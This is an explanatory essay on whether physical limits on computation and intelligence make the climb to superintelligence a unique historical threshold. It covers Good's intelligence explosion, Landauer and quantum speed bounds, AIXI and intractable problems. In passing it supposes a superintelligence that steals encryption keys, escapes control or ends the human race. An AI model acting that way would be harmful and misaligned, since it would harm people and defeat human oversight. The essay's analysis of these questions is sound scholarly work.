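# Do physical limits on intelligence make superintelligence a unique threshold in history?

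## What does the question mean, and where does it come from?

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that far exceeds human beings, including large groups of experts, at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many people who write about it expect its arrival to be a turning point unlike any other in history. One argument for this starts from physics. Every computer uses energy, takes up space and sends signals no faster than light, which limits what a machine of a given size can do. If intelligence has a limit too, the rise from human level towards that limit looks like something that can happen only once. If the rise is quick, the years or decades it takes would seem to have a special place in history.

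Step by step, the argument runs:

1. Intelligence has a ceiling, meaning a level of ability that no system can exceed, given the laws of physics or a stated stock of resources.
2. The ceiling lies far above human beings.
3. Once AI reaches human level, the climb towards the ceiling is short by historical standards.
4. Ability then stays near the ceiling.
5. So the climb is a unique episode.
6. So the climb is a uniquely important episode.

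Lines 5 and 6 are separate conclusions. A person can accept that the climb is unrepeatable and still deny that it matters more than other periods. The step from "this can happen only once" to "this matters more than anything else" assumes that unrepeatable rises in ability shape the future more than other events, and none of the four premises provides that assumption.

The argument needs a high ceiling on intelligence, a fast climb towards it and no large fall afterwards. If the ceiling were only a little above human ability, the climb might resemble the growth of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous 1960 model had it reaching infinity in 2026, but Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, points out that the United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. That would be a sevenfold rise in two centuries,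 perhaps never to be repeated, yet nobody thinks of it as the hinge of history. If the ceiling were very high but the climb took ten thousand years, the climb would still be unrepeatable, but it would be an era rather than a threshold, and people in the middle of it might not notice anything odd. If ability could fall a long way, for example after a war that destroyed every chip factory, the climb could happen again.

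### Three senses of "special"

A child grows from about 50 centimetres at birth to perhaps 170 as an adult. Its height more than triples, and it never triples again. The growth of AI would be special in this *once-only* sense if no later growth by a similar factor were possible.

A period is special in the *speed* sense if ability rises faster in it than in any other. This doesn't make the period unrepeatable, just as the motorway can be the fastest part of a long drive and the driver can still take it again next week.

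A period is special in the *importance* sense if what happens in it shapes the long-run future more than what happens in any other period. Similarly, a couple can sign a thirty-year mortgage in an afternoon and settle where they live and what they can afford for decades, even though nothing grows that afternoon and they may sign another mortgage later.

The three can happen at different times in a single life. Children grow fastest in their first year, long before they near their adult height, and they may make the decisions that most shape their lives after they have stopped growing.

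A ceiling bears most directly on the once-only sense, but much of the existing debate is about speed and importance. Thorstad, who thinks the case for explosive AI progress is weak, divides the "singularity hypothesis" into three components: a quantity (here the general intelligence of artificial agents), accelerating growth in that quantity, and a resulting discontinuity in human history. Neither the growth, which concerns speed, nor the discontinuity, which concerns importance, requires a ceiling. The hypothesis could be true even if intelligence had no upper limit, and a limit wouldn't make it true, since AI might slowly reach the limit over several centuries and never improve again.

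### Units and definitions

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so three orders of magnitude are a factor of a thousand and twelve are a factor of a trillion. The time needed to grow by a given number of orders depends heavily on the growth rate. Thorstad calculates that a quantity growing at 2 percent a year takes almost 350 years to rise by three orders of magnitude, while one that doubles every two years takes 20 years. Both periods might seem short compared with the few thousand years of recorded history, but only the second fits comfortably within a career.

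Researchers often measure the inputs to AI progress in effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a better training method gets the same result from a third of the computation, effective compute triples on the same hardware. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate its growth by multiplying three yearly trends. Each year, hardware provides about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten, or one order of magnitude a year. They warn that each factor is uncertain and that the uncertainties compound.

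Growth of one order of magnitude a year in effective compute does not imply the same growth in *intelligence*. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether ability grows in proportion to effective compute or whether each equal step in ability requires several times more compute than the last. There is also no agreed unit for measuring those steps. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) illustrates this problem with chess programs, which have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the standard rating for players. But Elo is a logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on the odds that one player beats another, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially.

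If no possible system is better than a certain one, that stays true however the scale for measuring intelligence is stretched, so a ceiling doesn't depend on the choice of scale. But stretching the scale can change which period of progress counts as the fastest. The meaning of "far above human beings" also depends on the scale. A gap of twelve orders of magnitude in computation has a definite meaning, but the same gap in intelligence has one only after somebody has chosen a scale and defended it.

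Human-level AI means an AI system about as able as a typical person across most cognitive tasks. Definitions of superintelligence vary. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers suggests a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Genewein and colleagues describe a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and that finishes in perhaps a tenth of the time. Either level could be near the physical limit on intelligence or far below it, so a system could become superintelligent with most of the possible improvement still to come.

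### Good's argument, and what a ceiling adds

The worry that machines might quickly overtake their makers is about as old as the computer. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing thought it probable that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). In a 1959 lecture, the statistician I. J. Good described how this could happen, with a sufficiently good machine put to work designing a better one. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gave the idea its best-known form, and opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

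Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Since people designed the ultraintelligent machine, it could design a machine better than itself. Its successor could do the same, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Later writers often end the quotation there, but the full sentence, as Vernor Vinge quotes it in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, adds the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

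The repetition is the part of the argument most open to attack. It assumes what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. But a 10 percent gain might allow a further gain of only 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Machines would then stall about a fifth above where they began, and the laws of physics would not be the cause. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, though he finds the thesis plausible on an intuitive measure of intelligence.

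In this argument, Good gives a reason for machines to surpass people, but he mentions no upper limit on their intelligence and gives no reason for them to stop improving. His word "last" means that people need not invent anything afterwards, because machines will do it better, though there may be no end of things left to invent.

If there is a physical limit on intelligence, only so many thousandfold rises in ability are possible, and a civilisation that has used them up cannot have another. That is a reason to think the rise to superintelligence cannot be repeated indefinitely. Without a limit, each thousandfold rise could be followed by another, and somebody looking back from much later would have no reason to single out the one that began at human level. The handover from human inventors to machines would still be a first, but history has many firsts, such as the first printed book.

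Chalmers grants that the laws of relativity and quantum mechanics keep an intelligence explosion from going on forever. But he thinks human brains are probably nowhere near the limits of what is physically possible, so machines might still far exceed human speed and intelligence within a relatively short time. He doesn't claim in this passage that ability will stay near those limits, or that such a rise could happen only once. He does think a singularity would be "one of the most important events in the history of the planet", but his reasons concern what superintelligent machines might do, such as curing diseases, ending poverty or ending the human race. Those reasons don't require the rise to be unrepeatable, so someone who doubts that a period is important because it is unique can still accept, on Chalmers's grounds, that this one would be extremely important.

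The word "singularity" has a separate origin. In 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technological progress so rapid that history seemed to approach a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Vinge, a science fiction writer, adopted the term in 1983 and made it widely known with his 1993 essay, in which he calls superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a much larger audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which emphasizes accelerating technological change in general. In mathematics, a singularity of this kind is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. Kurzweil did not expect a literal infinity, and Ord quotes him on how hard it is to explain infinite knowledge coming "from a finite world".

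### Three events, not one

"The arrival of superintelligence" can refer to at least three events: AI passing human level, AI ability rising at its fastest, and AI ability coming close to its physical limits. These need not happen in the same year, or even the same century.

Human level is defined by comparison with people and doesn't correspond to anything in physics. AI will probably not pass it on a clear date either. Genewein and colleagues expect that the first system to match a typical person on most cognitive tasks will already be superhuman at many of them, since existing systems are. Chalmers also observes that self-improvement could in principle begin with a system well below human level, if that system happened to be good at building better ones.

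Ord sketches an intelligence explosion in four stages. At first, ability grows at the pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the research, each round of improvement takes less time and the growth rate rises. Since no round can take zero time, growth then settles at a high, steady percentage rate, with machines doing all the work. Finally, ability nears a limit and levels off. Which stage is fastest depends on whether we measure percentage growth or absolute gain. Percentage growth peaks when research is fully automated. The largest absolute gain per year comes later, and on a simple S-shaped curve it comes halfway to the ceiling. If the ceiling were a trillion times human level on some suitable scale, the halfway point would be 500 billion times human level, and ability would have doubled nearly forty times since AI matched people.

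Intelligence may never get near the ceiling. Ord lists several things that might stop the climb early: the limits of silicon chips, the limits of neural networks, gaps in the training data, or a defect in the system that started the process. A civilisation that stopped early could mistake that point for the ceiling. But if it had only reached the limits of silicon, it might later find something better and start to climb again, and the argument from a ceiling works only if that can't happen.

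Premises 3 and 4 describe a climb that starts at human level and ends at the ceiling. In the popular picture, the threshold is usually human level alone, and the world changes once machines reach it. Genewein and colleagues suspect instead that if AI progress keeps accelerating, a series of transformative changes across many areas of science and technology is more likely than a single step.

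## How much computation do the laws of physics allow?

The first premise of the argument is that intelligence has an upper limit. We know more about the physical limits of computation than about those of intelligence, and whether limits on computation also limit intelligence is a separate question. Computation has four main physical limits. Erasing information requires energy. A given amount of energy can drive only so many operations per second. A region of a given size and energy can hold only so much information. No signal can travel faster than light.

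These limits don't by themselves fix the size of the largest possible computer. The first three restrict how much computation a given amount of energy or space allows, so a computer with more of either can do more. The maximum total also depends on the resources available, which could be one kilogram of matter or everything a civilisation can ever reach.

### The energy cost of erasing a bit

A bit is the smallest unit of information, a single 0 or 1. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule, about the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre, is therefore enough for at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.

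The basic laws of physics never destroy information, as Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. An erased bit ends up as 0 whether it began as 0 or 1, so the information about its original value must go somewhere else. If the information goes into another bit, the computer has only moved it. If it goes into the random motion of molecules, it becomes heat, and erasing one bit this way produces at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. Markov's *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) notes that an experiment confirmed this principle in 2012.

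A colder computer needs less energy per erasure. At 3 kelvin it needs a hundred times less than at room temperature, but on Earth a refrigerator must pump the heat out into warm surroundings, and even a perfect refrigerator would use all the energy saved. Cooling reduces total energy use only if the computer can release its heat somewhere cold, such as deep space.

AI chips spend most of their time multiplying and adding numbers, so the useful figure is operations per joule. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, converts the Landauer limit into this figure for 8-bit numbers. An operation takes in two numbers and outputs one, which erases eight bits, and the intermediate steps erase a few more. Rounding the total to ten erasures gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips in March 2025 managed about 10¹³,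 roughly six and a half orders of magnitude less. Running 10¹⁶ operations per second takes a kilowatt at the 2025 chips' efficiency and would take a third of a milliwatt at the Landauer limit.

The size of the gap is a rough estimate that depends on the chip and the assumed number of erasures. A newer chip with three times the efficiency would shrink the gap by half an order of magnitude. Ten erasures is also a low estimate, because an ordinary multiplication circuit contains many small logic gates that each erase information. If the true number were a hundred, the gap would shrink by a further factor of ten.

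### What silicon allows

Landauer's argument doesn't depend on silicon or transistors, and the technology that chipmakers use today will probably stop becoming more efficient well before it reaches his limit. Nearly all processors are CMOS devices, which store and process bits by switching electric charge in silicon transistors. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) estimates how efficient they could become, based on the energy lost in wires and an account of the main uses of energy in a fully optimised processor. It puts the maximum at 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule on 4-bit numbers, about 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time. The estimate is meant to be accurate only to within an order of magnitude. If it is, the best possible CMOS processors would be roughly four orders of magnitude less efficient than the Landauer limit allows.

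Much of the shortfall comes from moving information, which the Landauer calculation leaves out. Markov reports that wires, and the repeaters that boost their signals, used 30 to 60 percent of the energy in conventional chips. He also describes transistors whose insulating layers were already only several atoms thick, so they could not get much thinner.

But limits of this kind have a poor record as predictions. Optical theory suggests that light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres can't print features smaller than about 69 nanometres, which would rule out transistors with 65-nanometre features. Manufacturers worked out how the image would blur, distorted the stencils to compensate, and got down to 14 nanometres with the same light. The limit applied only to one way of printing. A limit on every possible computer has to come from something that no change of method can avoid, and even the Landauer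 limit doesn't quite qualify.

### Reversible computing

Landauer's argument covers only operations that lose information. AND outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, and applying it again restores the original. Because NOT loses no information, the Landauer limit sets no minimum on the heat it must release.

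A reversible computer uses only operations that it can undo. One of them, the Toffoli gate, takes in three bits and flips the third if the first two are both 1. Applying it twice restores the starting bits. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up holding the AND of the other two, which don't change. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that reversible operations are enough for any computation. The machine still needs energy to run, but in principle it can draw the energy from a battery and return it after each step.

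The first problem is memory. A computer that never erases anything fills up with old inputs and intermediate results. The usual remedy is to copy out the answer and then run the computation backwards to clear the workspace, which roughly doubles the number of steps. Adding blank memory only delays the need to erase. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) shows that a machine supplied with blank memory can fill it with information while giving off arbitrarily little heat, but someone has to prepare that memory beforehand and erase it before using it again.

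Reversible computing is also slow, since the heat approaches zero only as the steps become very gradual. Real machines also make errors, and Lloyd calculates that correcting them releases at least kT ln 2 of heat for each wrong bit, because the correction removes the error's record from the computer. With one error in every million operations, the minimum heat per operation would still be only a millionth of the Landauer limit for ordinary computers.

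Hardware is far behind the theory. Markov described superconducting circuits, running at 4 kelvin, that dissipated less than Landauer's minimum, but they apparently failed to scale up and were no more practical than other low-power designs. Reversible logic also does little for conventional chips, which lose much of their energy in their wires. Forethought still treated reversible computing as an uncertain prospect in 2025, and Takahashi and Hayashi describe efficiencies near the Landauer limit as "far beyond current hardware". So kT ln 2 is a firm limit for machines that erase information as they compute, as ordinary computers do, but it isn't an absolute limit on operations per joule.

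### Operations per second

Any computer, reversible or not, takes time to change its state. In quantum mechanics, a system with one exact energy does not observably change. A system changes only when its state combines components with different energies. These components drift out of step, and they do so faster when their energies are further apart. A system with little energy therefore changes slowly.

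In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, Margolus and Levitin turn this into an exact bound. The overlap between a system's starting state and its current state begins at 1 and is 0 when the two are perfectly distinguishable. They prove that reaching 0 takes at least h/(4E), where h is Planck's constant (6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds) and E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level. If each operation requires one such change, the maximum rate is 4E/h operations per second. Physicists usually write this as 2E/(πħ), where ħ is h divided by 2π.

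One kilogram of matter has 9 × 10¹⁶ joules of energy (E = mc²), which limits it to about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. That limit applies to a system flipping back and forth between two states. A system that passes through a long series of distinct states, as most computations do, can run at only half that rate. For each joule, this is about 3 × 10³³ operations per second. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't raise the total, because each then runs proportionately slower.

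The mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann reached a similar number much earlier. In *From Self-Organizing Systems-1962* (1962), he conjectured that no system, artificial or living, can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram, or 2 × 10⁵⁰ per kilogram. He counted the bits that flow through a machine's internal channels, whereas Margolus and Levitin count changes of state. *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review of the field, describes the validity of his derivation as largely disputed, and Lloyd reports the criticism that it misreads the uncertainty principle. The agreement between the two figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because dividing mc² by Planck's constant gives something near 10⁵⁰ for one kilogram.

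A more serious objection to the modern version is that the theorem limits how soon a system can reach a perfectly distinguishable state, and treating that as one step of a computation requires a further assumption. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, describes theoretical systems in which this assumption fails. Their computing speed, relative to their energy, grows without limit as the computation gets longer. He argues that energy alone can't cap computing speed, and that a cap also requires limits on how densely information can be packed and how fast it can travel. Physics seems to have both limits, so I don't think his result removes the ceiling, but it makes the figure of 5 × 10⁵⁰ less secure than the theorem behind it.

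*Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) points out that quantum computers already reach the limit if E counts only the energy of the interactions that carry out each operation. That excludes nearly all of a quantum computer's energy, which is in its mass and contributes nothing to the computation. Living things process information far more slowly than the limit allows, except in some steps of photosynthesis.

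### Storage and distance

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived a limit on storage. A region of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. Storing information takes distinguishable states, and a system has more of them when it has more energy or more room. For a kilogram of matter within a radius of five centimetres, the limit is about 10⁴² bits. Squeezing the kilogram into a smaller space lowers the limit. At a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres, it becomes a black hole, which holds exactly as much as the formula allows, in this case 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, or about five million gigabytes.

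A larger computer can store more information but takes longer to move it between its parts. A processor running at 5 gigahertz completes a cycle every 0.2 nanoseconds. In that time, light travels six centimetres. Markov observes that this is already close to the size of a chip, and signals in real wires are slower than light. Light would need 43 milliseconds, or about 200 million cycles, to cross a computer the size of the Earth, and more than eight hours to cross one as wide as Neptune's orbit.

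During those eight hours, each part of the machine works without the far side's latest results. The machine could still do a vast amount of computation, but it would behave more like a scattered population that communicates by post than like one mind. It would be well suited to tasks that split into independent pieces, while tasks in which every step depends on the one before would gain little from its size.

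Markov reports a result by Fisher on how signal speed limits parallel computing. In t cycles, a signal can reach only the processors within a distance proportional to t. In three dimensions that is about t³ processors, and each can perform at most t steps, so together they perform at most about t⁴ steps. A job that takes one processor a trillion steps therefore needs at least about a thousand cycles, however many processors there are. Markov considers this one of the few reasonably tight limits on computation, whereas he finds the energy limits far too loose to constrain practical designs.

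Gravity limits how large a computer can grow. Roberts, in *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, calculates that about 10³⁷ of today's AI servers, at 130 kilograms each, would collapse into a black hole if put together. They would weigh as much as several hundred million suns, so a growing computer would probably reach some other limit first.

### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd combines these limits in an imaginary computer, the "ultimate laptop", with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If its operators could convert all of its mass into usable energy, guide it through exactly the states the program requires and shut out every disturbance, it would perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

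To estimate its memory, he calculates how many states that much energy could be in if it were all radiation in a litre. The radiation would have a temperature of nearly 600 million kelvin and could store 2 × 10³¹ bits, far below Bekenstein's bound. Each bit can flip about 10¹⁹ times a second. A bit flips about ten billion times while light crosses the machine, so even a litre is too big to work as a single unit at these speeds.

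No known material could contain the laptop's memory, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Errors are as serious a problem, because the machine has to radiate them away and its surface can carry off only so many bits per second. Lloyd calculates that fewer than one operation in ten billion can be allowed to go wrong, and that even then 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the power output of the Sun, would have to flow through a machine the size of a milk carton. He concludes that the computer would need to run below the maximum speed.

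His more modest design keeps the kilogram as ordinary matter and stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. With about 10²⁵ nuclei, each flipping 10¹⁵ times a second, it reaches 10⁴⁰ operations per second. This avoids the explosion but not the heat problem. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than a hundred times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Getting near even this rate would therefore require reversible computing and extremely low error rates. Lloyd adds that reading and rewriting a memory of 10²³ bits, at a trillion bits per second, would take thousands of years.

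### A limit for the whole future

In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman ask how much information a civilisation could process if it gathered all the energy within its reach. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, sufficiently distant matter is permanently out of reach. In their scenario, self-copying machines spread out at nearly the speed of light, turn the matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. The expansion weakens the beams on the way, and at most about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules could ever arrive.

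An accelerating universe also has a minimum temperature, and keeping a computer any colder takes a constant supply of energy. Dividing the total energy by kT ln 2 at that temperature gives a total of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits for the rest of time. Leaving the computers spread out and having them send back only their results would yield about a sixth as much. By coincidence, Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* gives a similar limit, 10¹²⁰, for the number of operations the universe can have performed so far.

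The calculation assumes that dark energy, whatever drives the acceleration, keeps a constant density. If it grows stronger, the limit becomes much stricter. If it fades away, the horizon may disappear, which would remove this particular limit.

Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law, which they take as a doubling of computing power every 18 months to two years, can't continue for more than 600 years. They don't show how they convert bits to years, but 600 years is 400 doublings at 18 months each, enough to turn one bit into about 10¹²⁰. If that is their calculation, it starts from a single bit, so growth from existing computing power would reach the limit sooner. Lloyd compares a computer of his day with the ultimate laptop and calculates that Moore's law would take 250 years to cover the forty orders of magnitude between them.

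Both figures hold only if the doubling continues, which Lloyd thinks is highly unlikely. They also show that the exact limit matters little under steady exponential growth. If the limit were a trillion times higher than physicists think, computers following Moore's law would reach it only 60 to 80 years later.

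## Does a limit on computation put a limit on intelligence?

A limit on computation does put a limit on intelligence in one sense. A machine of limited size and energy can store only a finite number of bits, so there are only finitely many ways to build and program it. If all of these possible machines took the same test, at least one would get a score that none of the others could beat. That score is a ceiling for machines of that size and energy, whatever the test measures.

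The argument doesn't establish how high the best score is, or whether a shortage of computation keeps it from being higher. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines a world of only tic-tac-toe games. The best strategy never loses, and any cheap computer can find it, because there are at most 362,880 orders in which the players can fill nine squares. A computer a trillion times faster would play the same moves sooner. Chess also has a best strategy, which is to follow every possible line of play to the end of the game and choose the move with the best guaranteed result. That takes so much computation that Hutter expects machines to approach perfect play without reaching it. He says the universe might contain barely enough matter for a perfect chess player, but probably not enough for a perfect Go player.

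A limit on computation restricts how well a player can do at chess, but not at tic-tac-toe, which takes little computation to play perfectly. Whether it restricts intelligence in general depends on how many tasks resemble chess and on what those tasks require besides computation.

### A measure with a maximum

A measure of general intelligence has to cover many tasks. Hutter and another AI researcher, Shane Legg, proposed the best-known formal one in *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007). They define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything the agent can act on that returns observations and a reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins the best guess is always one head, which wins half the time,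 and no amount of thinking improves on that. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess.

The measure covers every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, and the total reward in each is at most 1. There are infinitely many of these environments, so they can't all count equally. Simpler ones count for more. If K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces environment μ, then μ has a weight of 2 to the power −K(μ). Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 30 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 20. The score of an agent π is

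Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ, and the sum runs over all the environments. The weights add up to no more than 1, so the score always lies between 0 and 1.

The preference for simplicity is a version of Occam's razor, the principle that the best explanation is the simplest one that fits the evidence. Most people who see the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 to come next. Legg and Hutter point out that the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits these four numbers, but gives 58 next.

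An imaginary agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world, gives simpler ones a higher starting probability, updates the probabilities as observations come in, and chooses the action with the best expected long-run reward. It doesn't do best in every environment. Legg and Hutter describe a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". He hands over the note only after a yes. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player says yes, but in this game a yes to that note gets the player shot. A player who hadn't spotted the pattern might survive. AIXI would presumably say yes and be shot, but it would still have the best average across all environments.

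On this measure, then, intelligence has a maximum even with unlimited computation. This is partly true by definition, because a score that averages success can't rise above complete success. A better reason, shown by the coin game, is that some rewards depend on things no agent can know in advance.

No computer can run AIXI. Weighing its hypotheses requires knowing which programs would produce what it has observed, but some programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them. A real machine can only run some of the programs for a limited time, and improve its estimates by running more of them for longer. The universal intelligence measure has the same problem. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call it "only asymptotically computable", so a practical test can only approximate it. Like perfect play in chess, AIXI is a standard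 that machines can approach but never reach, and limits on computation partly determine how close they get.

Brute force wouldn't get them very close. Genewein and colleagues warn that brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for each equal gain in intelligence. In *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, Özkural (2015) quantifies a similar problem, searching all possible programs for a hidden rule. Each extra bit in the rule doubles the search. With 10¹²⁰ operations, roughly the most the universe could have performed so far, the search is guaranteed to find only rules of up to about 400 bits, or 50 characters of plain text. A trillion times more computation would add about five characters. Özkural concludes that learning has to be incremental, with each new idea building on ideas the system already has.

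The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, reject the measure's weights altogether because they know of no serious reason to believe that simple environments are more likely to be real than complex ones. Genewein and colleagues say that the weights follow from first principles, but they acknowledge the criticism that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong way to measure AI in this one. The weights also depend on the programming language, because program length does. Switching languages changes the length by at most a fixed number of bits, which theorists often ignore, but if that number is 100, an environment's weight can change by a factor of about 10³⁰. Each language has its own top-ranked AIXI, but the ranking of the other agents can change a good deal.

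### Problems that more computation barely helps

Genewein and colleagues list several limits that would apply to any superintelligence. Besides the physical limits on computers, these include the time that experiments take, the difficulty of rearranging matter, incomplete knowledge, problems that take too much computation to solve, and questions that no computation can settle.

Exhaustive search is the clearest example of a method that needs too much computation. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves to choose from, so looking one move further ahead multiplies the number of positions by 35. Even a thousandfold improvement in hardware would add only about two moves of look-ahead. Replacing a supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second with Lloyd's "ultimate laptop" would provide at least 10³² times more computation, but would add only about 21 moves, or ten or eleven for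 each player.

Forecasting has a similar problem. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in the starting measurements grow until the forecast is useless. If these errors double every two days, measuring everything a thousand times more accurately adds about ten doublings, or 20 days of useful forecast. Another thousandfold improvement adds another 20 days. A faster computer doesn't help much, because the errors would grow at the same rate even in a perfect simulation.

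Missing data can be worse, because collecting far more data of the same kind may not help. Suppose 70 percent of the people in a survey answer a yes-or-no question, and half of those say yes. The true share of yes is 35 percent if everyone who didn't answer would have said no, and 65 percent if they would all have said yes. Dominitz and Manski show that this range is always as wide as the share of people who didn't answer, so surveying a million times more people would still leave it at 30 percentage points if the same share refused. Recent election polls in the United States often have response rates below 2 percent, so their answers alone would leave a range of at least 98 points.

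Pollsters get useful results only by making assumptions, for instance that people who don't answer resemble those who do. Dominitz and Manski argue that stronger assumptions give more precise conclusions but make them less credible. Medical researchers face a version of this problem that no survey method can fix, because they can see how a patient does on one treatment but not how the same patient would have done on the other. Randomly assigning treatments helps a great deal, but in real trials some patients drop out or don't take what they were given.

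Experiments can also be slow. If nobody can simulate an organism accurately enough, finding out what a drug does to people over twenty years takes about twenty years. Researchers who think a million times faster can design a better trial and analyse the results at once, but they still have to wait for the trial to run.

Finally, some problems have no general method of solution. Suppose a program could always determine correctly whether any given program will eventually stop. A programmer could then write a program that runs this checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, running forever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping if the prediction is that it will run forever. The checker is wrong either way, so it can't exist. Walsh (2016) says in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that no improvement in performance will make such problems solvable.

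### How often the worst case comes up

Most of these results concern the hardest version of a problem or the crudest way of solving it. Strong chess programs avoid exhaustive search by using methods such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that can't affect the decision. At best, pruning lets a program look about twice as far ahead with the same amount of work and still find the move that an exhaustive search to that depth would find. Programs also estimate how good a position is without playing it out. Genewein and colleagues observe that giving more computation to brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic task, including chess, and that the breakthroughs came from searching more efficiently.

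The same is true outside chess. A delivery driver with 20 stops can visit them in more than 2 × 10¹⁸ orders, yet ordinary software finds a good route in moments. No method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop, but programmers often prove that a particular one will. Genewein and colleagues caution that many limits from complexity theory are worst-case limits, and that approximate solutions often do far better in practice.

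Walsh accepts that much of AI consists of shortcuts for problems that are intractable in the worst case. But he argues that even a superhuman intelligence couldn't solve some classes of problems well, or even approximately. Encryption is a likely example. Its designers look for problems with no known shortcut, so that each extra bit in a key doubles the work of guessing it. Nobody has proved that no shortcut exists, but if none does, a superintelligence would have to steal the key rather than work it out.

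As with stealing the key, an agent can often avoid a problem it can't solve. A sailor doesn't need a forecast for the whole voyage if she can check the sky each morning and change course. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), a study of human expertise and how AI could improve on it, accepts that prediction has real limits but finds that in practice they hardly restrict how capable AI could become. That seems right for tasks that allow frequent correction, but less convincing for decisions that have to be right the first time, such as whether to release a new organism into the wild.

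Ingenuity can also sometimes make up for missing data. Dominitz and Manski suggest filling gaps with other kinds of data, such as official records of the incomes that people wouldn't report to a survey. They see no sign that AI systems built on today's machine learning will beat people at choosing credible assumptions about what is missing. Their claim covers only that kind of AI, working with the data it has. A more capable system might find the official records or persuade more people to answer, though it still couldn't give the same patient both treatments.

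So there is good reason to think that no system could know or do everything, but it is much harder to say what the limits rule out. Genewein and colleagues admit that their list of limits doesn't easily settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain. The answer depends on details of biology and engineering that the general limits don't cover.

### Six kinds of ceiling

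Many of the things that could stop AI from improving are not limits on intelligence itself. Ord distinguishes six kinds of ceiling, and the right-hand column below adds what might raise each one.

| Ceiling | What sets it | What might raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner must do experiments, can lose an unfair game and can't predict everything | Nothing |
| Intelligence per unit of resources | The best use of the matter and energy within reach | More matter and energy |
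| Type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip | Another kind of computer |
| Type of algorithm | The best possible neural network | Another kind of algorithm |
| Training data | Knowledge that the available data lacks, such as skills that are hard to put into words | New data |
| Starting system | A weakness in the AI that began the climb | A new start with a different system |

Only the first two are strict ceilings. The other four might stop progress temporarily, though possibly for a very long time.

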